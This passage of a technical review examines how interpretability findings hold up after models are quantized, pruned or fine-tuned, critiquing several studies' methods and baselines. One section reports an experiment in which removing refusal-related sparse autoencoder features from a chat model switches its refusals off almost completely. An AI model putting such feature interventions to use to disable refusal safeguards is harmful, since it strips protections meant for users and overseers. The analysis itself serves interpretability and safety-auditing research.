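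Rarity has the largest coefficient in the regression, and it is positive, so rarer features survive better when the other statistics are equal. This is probably because rarity also measures signal strength once mean activation is held fixed. A feature's mean activation over all tokens is how often it is active times how strong it is when active. If two features have the same mean and one is active half as often, that one must be twice as strong when active.

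The individual coefficients mean little in any case. Duan warns that the predictors are correlated, but one of the four is completely redundant, because the logarithm of the peak-to-mean ratio is exactly the log peak minus the log mean. Many different sets of coefficients would therefore fit equally well, and the regression's penalty on large coefficients determines which set it returns. This redundancy doesn't affect the AUC.

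Features with high peaks may also have an advantage partly because Duan scores survival by Pearson correlation, which gives most weight to the largest values. For example, a feature might be active on 1,000 of 500,000 tokens, with an activation of 2 on 990 of them and 60 on the other ten. If quantization switched it off on the 990 and left the ten unchanged, the correlation would still be 0.95, and the feature would count as surviving despite vanishing from 99% of the tokens where it had been active. Correlation also ignores scale. If every activation of a feature fell by half, its score would be a perfect 1, but a monitor with a fixed cutoff could miss most of its cases.

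The regression would be most useful to a team that wants to know which features are fragile before it quantizes a model. But Duan fitted and tested it within one model at one bit-width, and fitting it requires the survival results it is supposed to predict. A team that has already run the quantized model can look at the correlations directly. The regression saves work only if it can be fitted on one model or quantizer and then predict survival on another. The coefficients have the same signs in both models, which is encouraging, but Duan doesn't report training on Pythia and predicting Gemma.

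### Did perplexity really improve?

Duan's main claim is that perplexity can fail to reflect damage to features. At INT7, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of its features blurred. An engineer comparing formats by perplexity alone would conclude that INT7 is better than the original.

Duan checked whether the improvement at INT7 was a fluke. It appeared in all five random samples of text, ranging from 6.3% to 6.7%. The errors in the INT7 weights lie between those at INT8 and INT6, as expected. A second way of measuring perplexity also gave an improvement at INT7, of 6.5%, but it gave a 3.5% improvement at INT6, where the first method had shown perplexity getting worse.

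All of these checks are weakened by starting from a model that already performed badly. Before any rounding, Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 458.5, which is very poor for a modern model. This means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 458 equally likely tokens each time.

Duan's method accounts for some of this. The main runs split the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, so the model has almost no context at the start of each block. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* recommends overlapping windows, which usually give a better score because most tokens then have plenty of text before them. With 2,048-token windows that advance 512 tokens at a time, Duan measured a score of 46.4.

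But a perplexity of 46.4 is still far too high. *QERA* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on correcting quantization error, reports 13.08 for Gemma-2-2B on WikiText-2. The evaluation software it used normally reports perplexity per word, which is higher than perplexity per token, so the true gap is probably wider. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) reports 10.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a newer model with about half as many parameters.

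| Model | Source | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, blocks of 256 | Duan | 458.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, overlapping windows | Duan | 46.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Taylor and McCoy | 10.8 |
| Pythia-70M, blocks of 512 | Duan | 67.8 |

The last row is the most revealing because it shows a model with 70 million parameters scoring almost seven times better than one with over two billion. The two models use different tokenizers and block lengths, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller model should not be that far ahead. Duan attributes the score of 458 to the missing context between blocks and describes the overlapping-window figures as a check on the trend rather than a benchmark result. Neither point explains why those figures are also several times too high.

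A missing beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token is a likely cause. Gemma models expect this special marker at the start of every text and do badly without it. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, saishf pointed out that Gemma 2 had suspiciously low results on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and the maintainers found that their software wasn't adding the BOS token consistently. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, smart-liu got terrible results from Gemma-7B for the same reason. Duan describes cutting one long stream of tokens into blocks or windows but doesn't mention putting a BOS token at the start of each.

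This is a guess, but checking the code Duan released could settle it. It fits the fact that both evaluations went wrong even though they ran on different software. Badly prepared text would have affected both, while a badly loaded model would probably have affected only one.

Suppose the baseline is faulty. With overlapping windows, Duan's full-precision loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 3.837, and INT7 lowered it by 0.067. A perplexity of 13.08 corresponds to a loss of 2.571, so the baseline would be too high by about 1.27. If rounding removed about 5% of that excess, that would account for the entire improvement. The finding would then be that rounding partly cancels an evaluation error, and we could not infer anything from it about a model in normal use.

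The size of the improvement, 6%, supports the same conclusion. Quantizing a properly working model sometimes lowers perplexity slightly. Taylor and McCoy measured 8.849 for Llama 4 Scout at 16 bits and 8.840 at FP8, an improvement of only 0.1%.

A missing BOS token would distort the survival rates too, because the SAE measurements came from the same 256-token blocks. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the BOS token when attending to other tokens wouldn't be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing it from Gemma 7B's input makes the attention maps much smoother, and argues that the BOS token normally keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. Without it, rounding errors on one token could spread more easily to others. In that case, more than 51% of Gemma's features would survive INT6 in normal use. But the SAE would also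 be working on activations unlike those it was trained on, and it's hard to say how that would affect a correlation. Duan could have tested for this by reporting how well the SAE reconstructs the full-precision activations.

The Pythia results still support a weaker claim, that features can blur with only a small rise in perplexity. Pythia's perplexity never improves, but at INT7 it rises by only 2.3% while 13.7% of features blur. An engineer might well accept that rise without noticing that the features had changed. At INT6 the rise is 14.7%, which most people would notice.

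In Duan's results, perplexity and feature survival mostly agree at INT8, where both look fine, and at INT4, where both look awful. They diverge at INT7 and INT6. Some 6-bit formats exist for running models on personal computers, but 7-bit weights are rare in practice. Duan didn't test a 4-bit quantizer that keeps perplexity low, which is the most important case for deployment.

### How far the survival rates generalize

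The survival rates depend heavily on the cutoff. At INT6 the median correlation among Gemma's features is 0.903, so a cutoff of 0.9 falls almost exactly in the middle of the distribution, and a slightly different one would give a very different headline. For Pythia, Duan reports how survival at INT6 changes:

| Cutoff | Pythia features surviving INT6 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.1% |
| 0.85 | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 62.4% |
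| 0.95 | 44.4% |

Duan argues that a feature with a correlation of 0.7 is "neither the original feature nor pure noise", which is fair. But the experiment doesn't show at what correlation a feature's label stops being accurate. Finding out would require reading the texts that activate the feature in the quantized model and checking whether a label such as "legal language" still describes them.

The choice of layer matters at least as much. At INT5, 94.7% of Pythia's features survive at layer 2 but only 38.0% at layer 4, a large difference for two layers of the same small model. Duan, who repeated the measurements at layer 2, writes that the pattern "also holds at a second layer", which is true in the sense that survival falls as bits are removed. The Gemma result covers only layer 12 of 26, so its 51.3% survival could be typical or quite unusual. Public SAEs exist for the other layers, so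 this could be tested.

Sampling error, by contrast, seems to be small. Pythia's survival at INT6 was 60.7%, 62.8% and 62.4% with 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, and between 63.0% and 64.4% on three random subsets of 100,000 tokens. Comparing the full-precision model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every active feature, so the software doesn't create differences. Duan ran all these checks on Pythia, so they can't rule out a problem with the Gemma setup.

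Duan's RTN quantizer also uses one scale for each row of weights instead of splitting the row into small groups, and a row in Gemma-2-2B usually has 2,304 weights or more. If weights were normally distributed, the largest in a group of 32 would be about a third smaller on average than the largest in a row of 2,304. Using groups of 32 would therefore shrink the rounding step by about a third, which is equivalent to adding about 0.6 bits of precision. Outliers in real weights would make the gain larger.

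In Zhang and colleagues' results for the same model, plain rounding at an average of 4.25 bits per weight raised perplexity by 24%, from 13.08 to 16.23. HQQ, a more careful method that also needs no calibration text, raised it by only 9% at the same size. Duan's INT4 raised it by 46%, although from that doubtful baseline. So it would be wrong to quote 12.4% as the share of features that survive 4-bit quantization in general. The share is probably higher with better quantizers, but perplexity can't be used to estimate how much higher, because whether it tracks feature survival is in dispute.

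Google also goes beyond plain rounding for its own releases. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it makes the official quantized versions by training each model for about 5,000 more steps with the rounding in place, using the original model's output probabilities as the target. One of the resulting formats is INT4 with one scale per channel, the same granularity as Duan's. This training should bring the outputs closer to the original's. Its effect on the features is unknown, since it changes the weights and the target covers only the outputs.

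Duan also kept the SAE frozen throughout, so the study can't distinguish drift from erasure. Duan didn't intervene on any feature either. If a team steers a model by adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, the steering might work exactly as before even if the feature's correlation drops to 0.6 after quantization, because adding a direction doesn't require the encoder to detect it on the right tokens. Duan names this as the next thing to test.

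### Reconstruction error in Gemma 3

The LessWrong post *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* reports a more optimistic result. It applies the official SAEs for Gemma 3 4B and 12B, at layers 17 and 24, to copies of the models in LLM.int8() and NF4. People use both formats in practice, and the models are larger than Duan's. The post measures the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, on about 200,000 tokens of general text.

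| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU, Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| FVU, Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |
| Change in loss, Gemma 3 4B | | +0.55% | +1.99% |
| Change in loss, Gemma 3 12B | | -0.30% | +2.69% |

The frozen SAEs reconstruct the compressed models' activations almost as well as those of the original models. The post concludes that developers can reuse an SAE instead of training a new one for each quantization level, but notes that good reconstruction doesn't prove the features are right.

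That caveat matters because FVU compares the served model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of those same activations, not with the reference model's activations. If quantization made a model represent Spanish text the way it used to represent Portuguese, the SAE would reconstruct the activations as well as before, using its Portuguese features. FVU wouldn't change, but Duan's correlations would drop sharply.

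The post's own control experiment suggests that the features did change. Quantization moved the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's reconstruction error on the original model. If the feature activations had stayed exactly the same, the reconstruction would have too, and the whole movement would have counted as extra error. FVU would then have at least doubled, assuming the movement was unrelated to the existing error. It hardly rose, so the reconstruction must have moved with the activations, which can only happen if the feature activations change.

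This is compatible with Duan's results, because quantization could keep the activations within the range that an SAE handles well and still change which features are active on which tokens. The post doesn't compare individual features, so it doesn't show how many would have passed Duan's cutoff.

The FVU values are also surprisingly low. Borobia and colleagues' SAEs left 37% of the variance in Gemma 3 1B unexplained, roughly a hundred times as much. That is a large gap, even for different models and SAEs. Perhaps a few entries of the residual stream have such large values that they account for most of the variance. FVU would then mainly measure how well the SAE reconstructs those entries, and changes in the rest might have little effect on it.

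A hobbyist's experiment shows that reconstruction scores can also mislead when quantization has badly damaged the model. The experiment used full-precision, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of gelu-2l, a tiny two-layer model, with a new SAE trained on each. At 8 bits, training went much as it did at full precision, with slightly worse reconstruction and slightly fewer features in use. At 4 bits, the reconstruction score looked excellent, but more than 80% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 100,000. The score depends on how much worse the model predicts when the SAE's output replaces its activations, and rounding to 4 bits had already made the predictions so bad that the replacement could do little further damage. The experiment didn't match features between versions, so it doesn't show whether the 8-bit model kept the same ones.

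No published study appears to track individual SAE features under GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 or FP8, even though these methods are much closer to what operators deploy than per-channel RTN. Such a study would need little compute. Duan's experiments took about 24 hours on A100 GPUs, including debugging, and the same procedure would work with a different quantizer and a BOS token at the start of each block.

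## Sparse autoencoder features after pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning and fine-tuning change the weights differently from rounding. Studies of them also compare the old SAE with a new one trained on the changed model, which Duan did not do. If the new SAE is no better, an operator can skip an expensive training run.

Gupte and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They tested only pruning and left quantization to future work, although their title refers to compressed models in general. They used Wanda to remove half of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices. On the pruned model, they compared the original public SAE, copies of it with 25% or 50% of their weights removed, and a new SAE trained from scratch. They hoped that pruning the SAE would imitate retraining it with almost no computation.

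They scored the Gemma SAEs with SAEBench, a public suite of tests. Explained variance is one minus FVU. Another test puts the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Spurious correlation removal uses a classifier trained on data in which gender and profession go together. It zeroes the features most closely tied to the unwanted attribute and measures how much better the classifier then identifies the wanted one. RAVEL tests whether changing a few features can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, and leave other facts about it alone. These are the results for the residual stream at layer 12:

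| | Original SAE | 25% pruned | 50% pruned | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| Loss with the SAE inserted (3.125 without) | 3.234 | 3.219 | 3.297 | 3.297 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 20 features | 0.304 | 0.306 | 0.269 | 0.076 |
| RAVEL, a city's country | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| RAVEL, a Nobel laureate's birth country | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
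| Active features per token | 82 | 89 | 87 | 4,659 |

The original SAE does about as well as the new one, or better, in most rows. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary.

The last row undermines that conclusion. The new SAE has 4,659 features active on an average token, but the vector it reconstructs has only 2,304 entries, and any 2,304 linearly independent directions are enough to write such a vector exactly. The new SAE therefore isn't sparse in any useful sense. Its training probably went wrong, so its performance is easy to match. A properly sparse SAE trained on the pruned model might have clearly outperformed the original.

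The results for the attention and MLP outputs are even less reliable. In the MLP test of the original SAE, the model's loss without any SAE is 5.056, but it is 3.125 in the tests of the other three SAEs. That number can't depend on the SAE, so the runs must have differed in some other way. The losses also appear to be rounded to steps of about 0.016, and in most of these runs, removing the whole output changes the loss by only three steps. This is why so many of the loss scores are exactly 0.667 or 1.

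Pruning the SAE had no clear benefit, since the unpruned original did about as well as the 25% copy and better than the 50% copy on most rows. On GPT-2, Gupte and colleagues could delete up to 90% of the SAE's weights, and 99% in some layers, with only slightly worse reconstruction of the MLP output and the residual stream. They see this as a sign of robustness. But deleting that many weights would almost certainly change which features are active, so the result also suggests that reconstruction error doesn't capture such changes well.

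### Official SAEs on pruned models

Gupte and colleagues ran every SAE on the pruned model, so their results don't show how much was lost through pruning. Borobia and colleagues compared two Gemma models with pruned copies, applying Google's official SAEs for the original models to both.

| Model | Pruning | Variance unexplained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 64 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 822 |
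| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| | Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 333 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 904 |
| | Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 2,359 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues recommend Wanda over magnitude pruning when interpretability matters, and consider the official SAEs usable on Wanda-pruned models up to 50% sparsity. The reconstruction figures support this, but the perplexities make it hard to accept. At 50% Wanda, Gemma 3 1B has a perplexity of 34,020, which is far too high for deployment. The SAE still explains 97.6% of the variance in its activations, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the model is broken.

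The perplexities may be wrong. The unpruned Gemma 2 2B has a perplexity of 410, close to the 458 that Duan measured with blocks of the same length, so a missing BOS token could be the cause here too. Borobia and colleagues suspect the short context instead. After 50% Wanda pruning, they report a perplexity of 904, while Gupte and colleagues report a loss of 3.125 for the same model, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 23. The two groups used different text, but that shouldn't produce a fortyfold gap.

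### Do rare features survive better?

For their main experiment, Borobia and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, before and after pruning, and matched pre-pruning features to post-pruning features by direction. Wanda preserved more matches than magnitude pruning. At 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved 67% in Gemma 3 and 79% in Gemma 2, compared with 52% and 21% for magnitude pruning. They write that Wanda also gave better perplexity in every model, but in their results for Gemma 3, magnitude pruning did better at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity.

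The researchers found that rare features survived much better than frequent ones. They sorted the original model's features into fifths by how often each was active and counted the matches in each fifth.

| Condition | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
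| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 50% | 22.5% | 0.1% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that frequent features carry generic information and depend on weights that many features share, so almost any deletion disturbs them. On this account, a rare feature depends on a few weights of its own.

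The similarity between rare features may also be an artifact of how the SAEs were trained. These SAEs keep only the 64 largest activations on each token, so a feature is trained almost entirely on the tokens where it is active. A rare feature gets little training and may stay close to its random starting direction. Since the two SAEs probably share a random seed, their rare features would point in similar directions however pruning had changed the model.

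The overall match rates fit this explanation well. After 50% Wanda pruning, Gemma 3 still matched 30.6% of the original's features, compared with 2.7% for the unpruned model with two different seeds. The pruned model is badly damaged, so its tenfold higher match rate is hard to explain by similarity to the original model. Measuring how far each feature moved from its starting direction would test this directly.

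Borobia and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the effect but have probably overstated its size. Duan used one frozen SAE throughout, which rules out any effect of the seed, and also found that frequent features failed more often under both rounding and pruning. But in that study a feature's rarity mattered only modestly compared with its peak activation.

This matters because they advise operators to check how often safety-relevant features are active, arguing that rarely active ones are much more likely to survive. A feature that matches only because it barely changed during training would falsely reassure those operators.

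### Geometric survival and causal importance

In Borobia and colleagues' removal test, features that kept their direction under pruning mattered no more to the output than the others. The test compared the 100 best-matched features with the 100 worst-matched on 64 prompts. For the unpruned Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched.

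It would make sense if geometric survival did not reliably indicate causal importance. The match score compares only the directions of two features, while a feature's importance also depends on how strongly it is active and how later layers respond to it. A feature could therefore have the same direction in both models without being causally important in either.

However, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. The Gemma 3 SAE has 9,216 features, of which 64 are active on any token, so an average feature is active on fewer than two of the 256 tokens in a prompt. Removing one feature therefore changes very little, and a divergence of 0.7 must come mostly from the SAE's reconstruction error. Subtracting the divergence caused by the full reconstruction would have shown how much the individual features contributed.

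### Rounding and pruning damage the same features

Duan compared pruning with quantization directly. For each model, Duan pruned just enough of the smallest weights to bring perplexity close to that of the INT6 version, which meant removing 17.5% of the weights in Pythia-70M and about 16% in Gemma-2-2B. Duan then scored every feature under both methods with the same frozen SAE.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
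|---|---|---|
| Features not surviving INT6 | 37.6% | 48.7% |
| Features not surviving pruning | 39.0% | 61.4% |
| Overlap of the two sets | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Rank correlation of damage | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The chance values are the overlaps that two unrelated sets of the same sizes would have.

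Gemma's overlap of 0.79 matches the maximum possible to two decimal places, because the two sets differ in size and their overlap can't exceed 48.7/61.4. So nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

This happened even though rounding slightly changes almost every weight, while the pruning left more than 80% of them unchanged. Duan again attributes the pattern to signal strength.

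If that is right, the shared weakness may have little to do with compression, and adding random noise to the weights might damage the same features in the same order. Duan didn't run this obvious control. If random noise also gave a rank correlation near 0.98, the ranking would reflect how strong each feature is, and perhaps how the correlation score treats weak features, rather than anything particular to rounding or pruning.

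A team that has measured which features are fragile under one compression method may be able to reuse that list for another, instead of rerunning the whole analysis for each new format. Nobody seems to have tested this with GPTQ or AWQ, or at the 50% sparsity that pruning studies often use. The list probably wouldn't carry over to fine-tuning, which does more than add noise to the activations.

### From a base model to its chat version

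A chat model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text, which developers then fine-tune to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many public SAEs were trained on base models, so it matters a lot in practice whether they also work on chat models.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, inserting the base SAE into the chat model raised the loss by almost the same amount as inserting the chat model's own SAE. This comparison excludes fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly BOS tokens and line breaks, which have unusually large activations that the base SAE reconstructed very badly. Training the Mistral base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed that problem, whereas training the chat SAE had taken 800 million.

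Sparse autoencoders did not transfer between the base and chat versions of the third model, the first-generation Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference between the two versions' weights.

The forum study *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found the same split with more specialised fine-tuning. It applied base SAEs to a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems and to a Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code. (Gemma-2b is the first-generation model again, not the Gemma-2-2B of the other experiments.)

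| | Mistral-7B, base to maths | Gemma-2b, base to Python |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.68 to 0.58 | 0.97 to -10.27 |
| Rise in loss with the SAE inserted | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.51 to 4.21 |
| Features never active | 0.8% to 0.6% | 48.1% to 0.1% |
| Mean cosine between the models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Mean correlation of a feature's activations | 0.96 | 0.39 |

An explained variance of -10.27 means that the SAE's squared error was about 11 times the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation would have given a far smaller error.

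The last row uses the same kind of correlation as Duan's survival score, so we can roughly compare fine-tuning with rounding. Mistral's 0.96 lies between Duan's averages for Gemma-2-2B at INT8 (0.966) and INT7 (0.943). On general text, a full round of maths training disturbed Mistral's features about as much as mild rounding disturbed Gemma's, though the models and SAEs differ.

The Gemma result is weaker evidence about the effect of Python training than it seems. The Python model started from the chat version of Gemma-2b, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that the base SAE fails on that version, so the Python training may have done little further harm.

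The cosine similarity between activations takes only minutes to measure, and it distinguished the good case from the bad one. But two cases are too few to set a cutoff, and a larger study suggests that an SAE can work even when the activations have changed a fair amount.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model, they first switched from ordinary web text to chat conversations on the base model, which increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the kind of text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen models lost hardly anything, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation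 in Qwen's original training data.

Overall, the base SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The true gap may be wider, because the chat SAEs had a quarter as much training data. Galichin and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. If unexplained variance starts at 0.20, a 9% rise takes it to 0.22 and a 9-point rise takes it to 0.29.

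The researchers next looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total in a typical model. The SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation still had only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of using the base activation in its place. But the sets of active features had an overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.1 to 0.5, which means the two models shared between 18 and 67 of their 100 active features. Some of this difference is inevitable, since the researchers chose these tokens because the activations differed.

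### The same direction with a different role

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses old features in new situations. For example, suppose researchers have labelled a feature "poisons". In the base model, the early layers add 3 units along the feature's direction whenever the text mentions a poison, and the later layers respond by making words like "toxic" more likely. Fine-tuning could change the early layers so that they also add 3 units when a user asks for help with a burglary, and change the later layers so that the same direction makes "I'm sorry" more likely.

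The feature's direction and threshold in the frozen SAE are unchanged, and the SAE's reconstruction is as good as before. But the label "poisons" no longer describes everything that activates the feature, or what the feature now does. Even a correlation test could miss this if it used encyclopedia articles, which contain no requests for help with burglaries. The 0.96 correlation for Mistral has this weakness because the test used the SAE's original training data rather than maths problems.

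The forum study originally contained a related error. It compared each feature's direct effect on next-token scores in the two Gemma models and found a correlation of 0.95, which seemed to show that the features still had the same function. As a later edit to the post explains, the test calculates those scores by multiplying the same frozen direction by each model's output matrix, so a high correlation shows only that fine-tuning barely changed the output matrix.

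The refusal experiment in *Feature Drift* provides better evidence. Galichin and colleagues used a base SAE for layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B to find the 64 features that respond most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. They did this separately for the base model and the chat model, and only 5 features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and used each approximation to intervene on the chat model.

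| | Chat model's 64 features | Base model's 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removal | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | About 50% | Under 5% |

Before the intervention, every response to the harmful prompts was safe. Intervening on the features that respond to harm in the chat model can therefore switch refusal off almost completely. These features all come from a dictionary learned on a model with no refusal training.

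The comparison is confounded, though, because the chat model received each instruction inside its chat template and the base model received it as plain text. The two sets of activations therefore came from different tokens in different contexts, and some of the 59 features missing from each list may be missing because of the formatting. Running both models on both formats would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model. The chat list also had an advantage in the interventions, because the refusal direction is itself a difference between the chat model's average activations.

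A base SAE can't show that fine-tuning created no new features. Its dictionary has no entry for a concept the base model lacked, so a new concept can appear only as a mixture of old features or as reconstruction error. A crosscoder avoids this restriction by learning one dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier work with crosscoders had reported concepts with no direction in the base model. If any of these concepts are genuine, an audit that uses only a base SAE will miss them, however well the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations.

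## Circuits, neurons and explanations after compression

When a model changes, a feature can keep its direction but play a different role in the network. Circuit studies examine these roles directly. Compression can invalidate their findings by making different components responsible for a behaviour, or by changing how strongly the same components act. For example, an attention head that copies a name into the answer may still do so after rounding, but only half as strongly.

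### Activation patching on one sentence

The GPT-2 small circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John has 26 attention heads. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists their roles. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others suppress the repeated name. "Name movers" copy "Mary" to the output, a few negative heads make "Mary" less likely, and backup heads compensate when the name movers fail.

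Researchers usually find such components by activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as replacing a component's activation with the one it has on a different input, then measuring the change in the output. For example, the original sentence can be paired with a version ending "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Suppose the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 4 on the original and -4 on the altered version. Researchers then run the altered version again, but give one head the output it had on the original. If the difference in scores rises from -4 to 0, this head recovers half of the gap between the two versions.

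Doing this in the reference model and in two served models might give these (invented) recoveries:

| | Reference model | Served model A | Served model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Head 2 | 10% | 6% | 45% |

In model A the same head leads, but more weakly. In model B, head 2 has taken over.

Patching also works between models. Researchers run both models on the same sentence and copy an activation from the reference model into the served model. If a wrong answer becomes right, the later layers still work and the fault lies earlier. Ablation is the reverse test, in which researchers set an activation to zero and measure how much the score falls.

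### Counting neurons

Singh and Sajjad used integrated gradients, a method that needs less computation. It estimates each neuron's contribution by adding up gradients as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real text. They looked at the MLP neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of five models. They counted a neuron as salient if its contribution exceeded 80% of the largest in its layer on at least one question from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions.

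| Salient neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

They report that quantization increases the count in smaller models and reduces it in larger ones, except in Llama-2-7B. This is weak evidence of a trend, since it comes from only five models and one is an exception. The totals also hide large changes in individual blocks. At 4 bits, the count in Mistral's first block fell from 513 to 142, while the count in its middle block barely changed.

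The bigger problem is that a count doesn't show which neurons are salient. The 1,393 salient neurons in 4-bit Llama could include nearly all of the original 1,280 or none of them. Singh and Sajjad had the data to calculate the overlap but don't report it.

Their other measures have the same limitation. They call a neuron dead if its activation stays within 0.1 of zero on every example (exactly zero in OPT-6.7B), so a neuron that had become active on the wrong examples would still count as alive. In OPT's first block, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits, while Llama, Qwen and Mistral had practically none at any precision. The number of highly correlated neuron pairs fell by 14% in 4-bit Phi-2 and rose by 8% in 4-bit Llama, so quantization had no consistent effect on redundancy either.

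Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, mostly changed little. It tended to get worse in the Qwen models and better in Mistral. Singh and Sajjad conclude that nothing they saw should discourage the use of quantization. That may be fair advice about deployment, although 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% accuracy on film reviews. Their conclusion doesn't support reusing a finding about particular neurons.

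### Signal degradation and computation collapse

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the responsible parts by intervening on them. They used GPTQ to quantize Llama-3.1-8B and three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then asked for facts with prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". Llama answered 7,777 prompts correctly at 16 bits, and the 4-bit version got 2,116 of those wrong. Most of the analysis concerns these failures.

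Copying the 16-bit model's early-layer activations at the last token of the subject into the 4-bit model restored much of the right answer's probability. Zeroing the activations at that position did the most harm in both models. So the 4-bit model apparently retrieves facts in the same place but less accurately, which Zhou and colleagues call *signal degradation*. The 2-bit model answered nothing correctly, and copying in good activations at the subject didn't help. Zhou and colleagues call this *computation collapse*.

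Measurements of individual components also differ sharply between the 4-bit and 2-bit models. On the failed facts, the cosine similarity between the compressed model's MLP outputs and the originals was about 0.8 at 4 bits and near zero at 2 bits. The 2-bit and 16-bit models shared fewer than one in five of their most active 1% of MLP neurons (an overlap score of about 0.1). The 2-bit model's errors lay mostly along the main directions of the original signal, with an alignment of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 at 4 bits.

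The ablation results for the 2-bit model add little, because the test measures how far the right answer's probability falls, and that probability was already so close to zero that setting any position to zero could barely lower it. The patching result is much better evidence, as is an experiment in which only the earliest layers were at 2 bits. On facts that the 4-bit model got right, rounding only the first layer of Llama to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 65%, and rounding the first two cut it to 42%, with every later layer still at 16 bits.

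Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits fixed 68% of the 4-bit failures. Amplifying the scores from the layer with the most confident prediction raised that to 75%. The same kinds of repair failed at 2 bits.

Some of this success comes from the choice of test set. It contains only facts that the 4-bit GPTQ model gets wrong, so that model scores zero by definition, and almost any change to the rounding errors will fix a few. Without any repair, AWQ gets 28% of the same facts right at 4 bits and 18% at 3 bits. That makes 28% a fairer baseline than zero, though the repaired model still scores well above it.

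### Which components matter, and in what order

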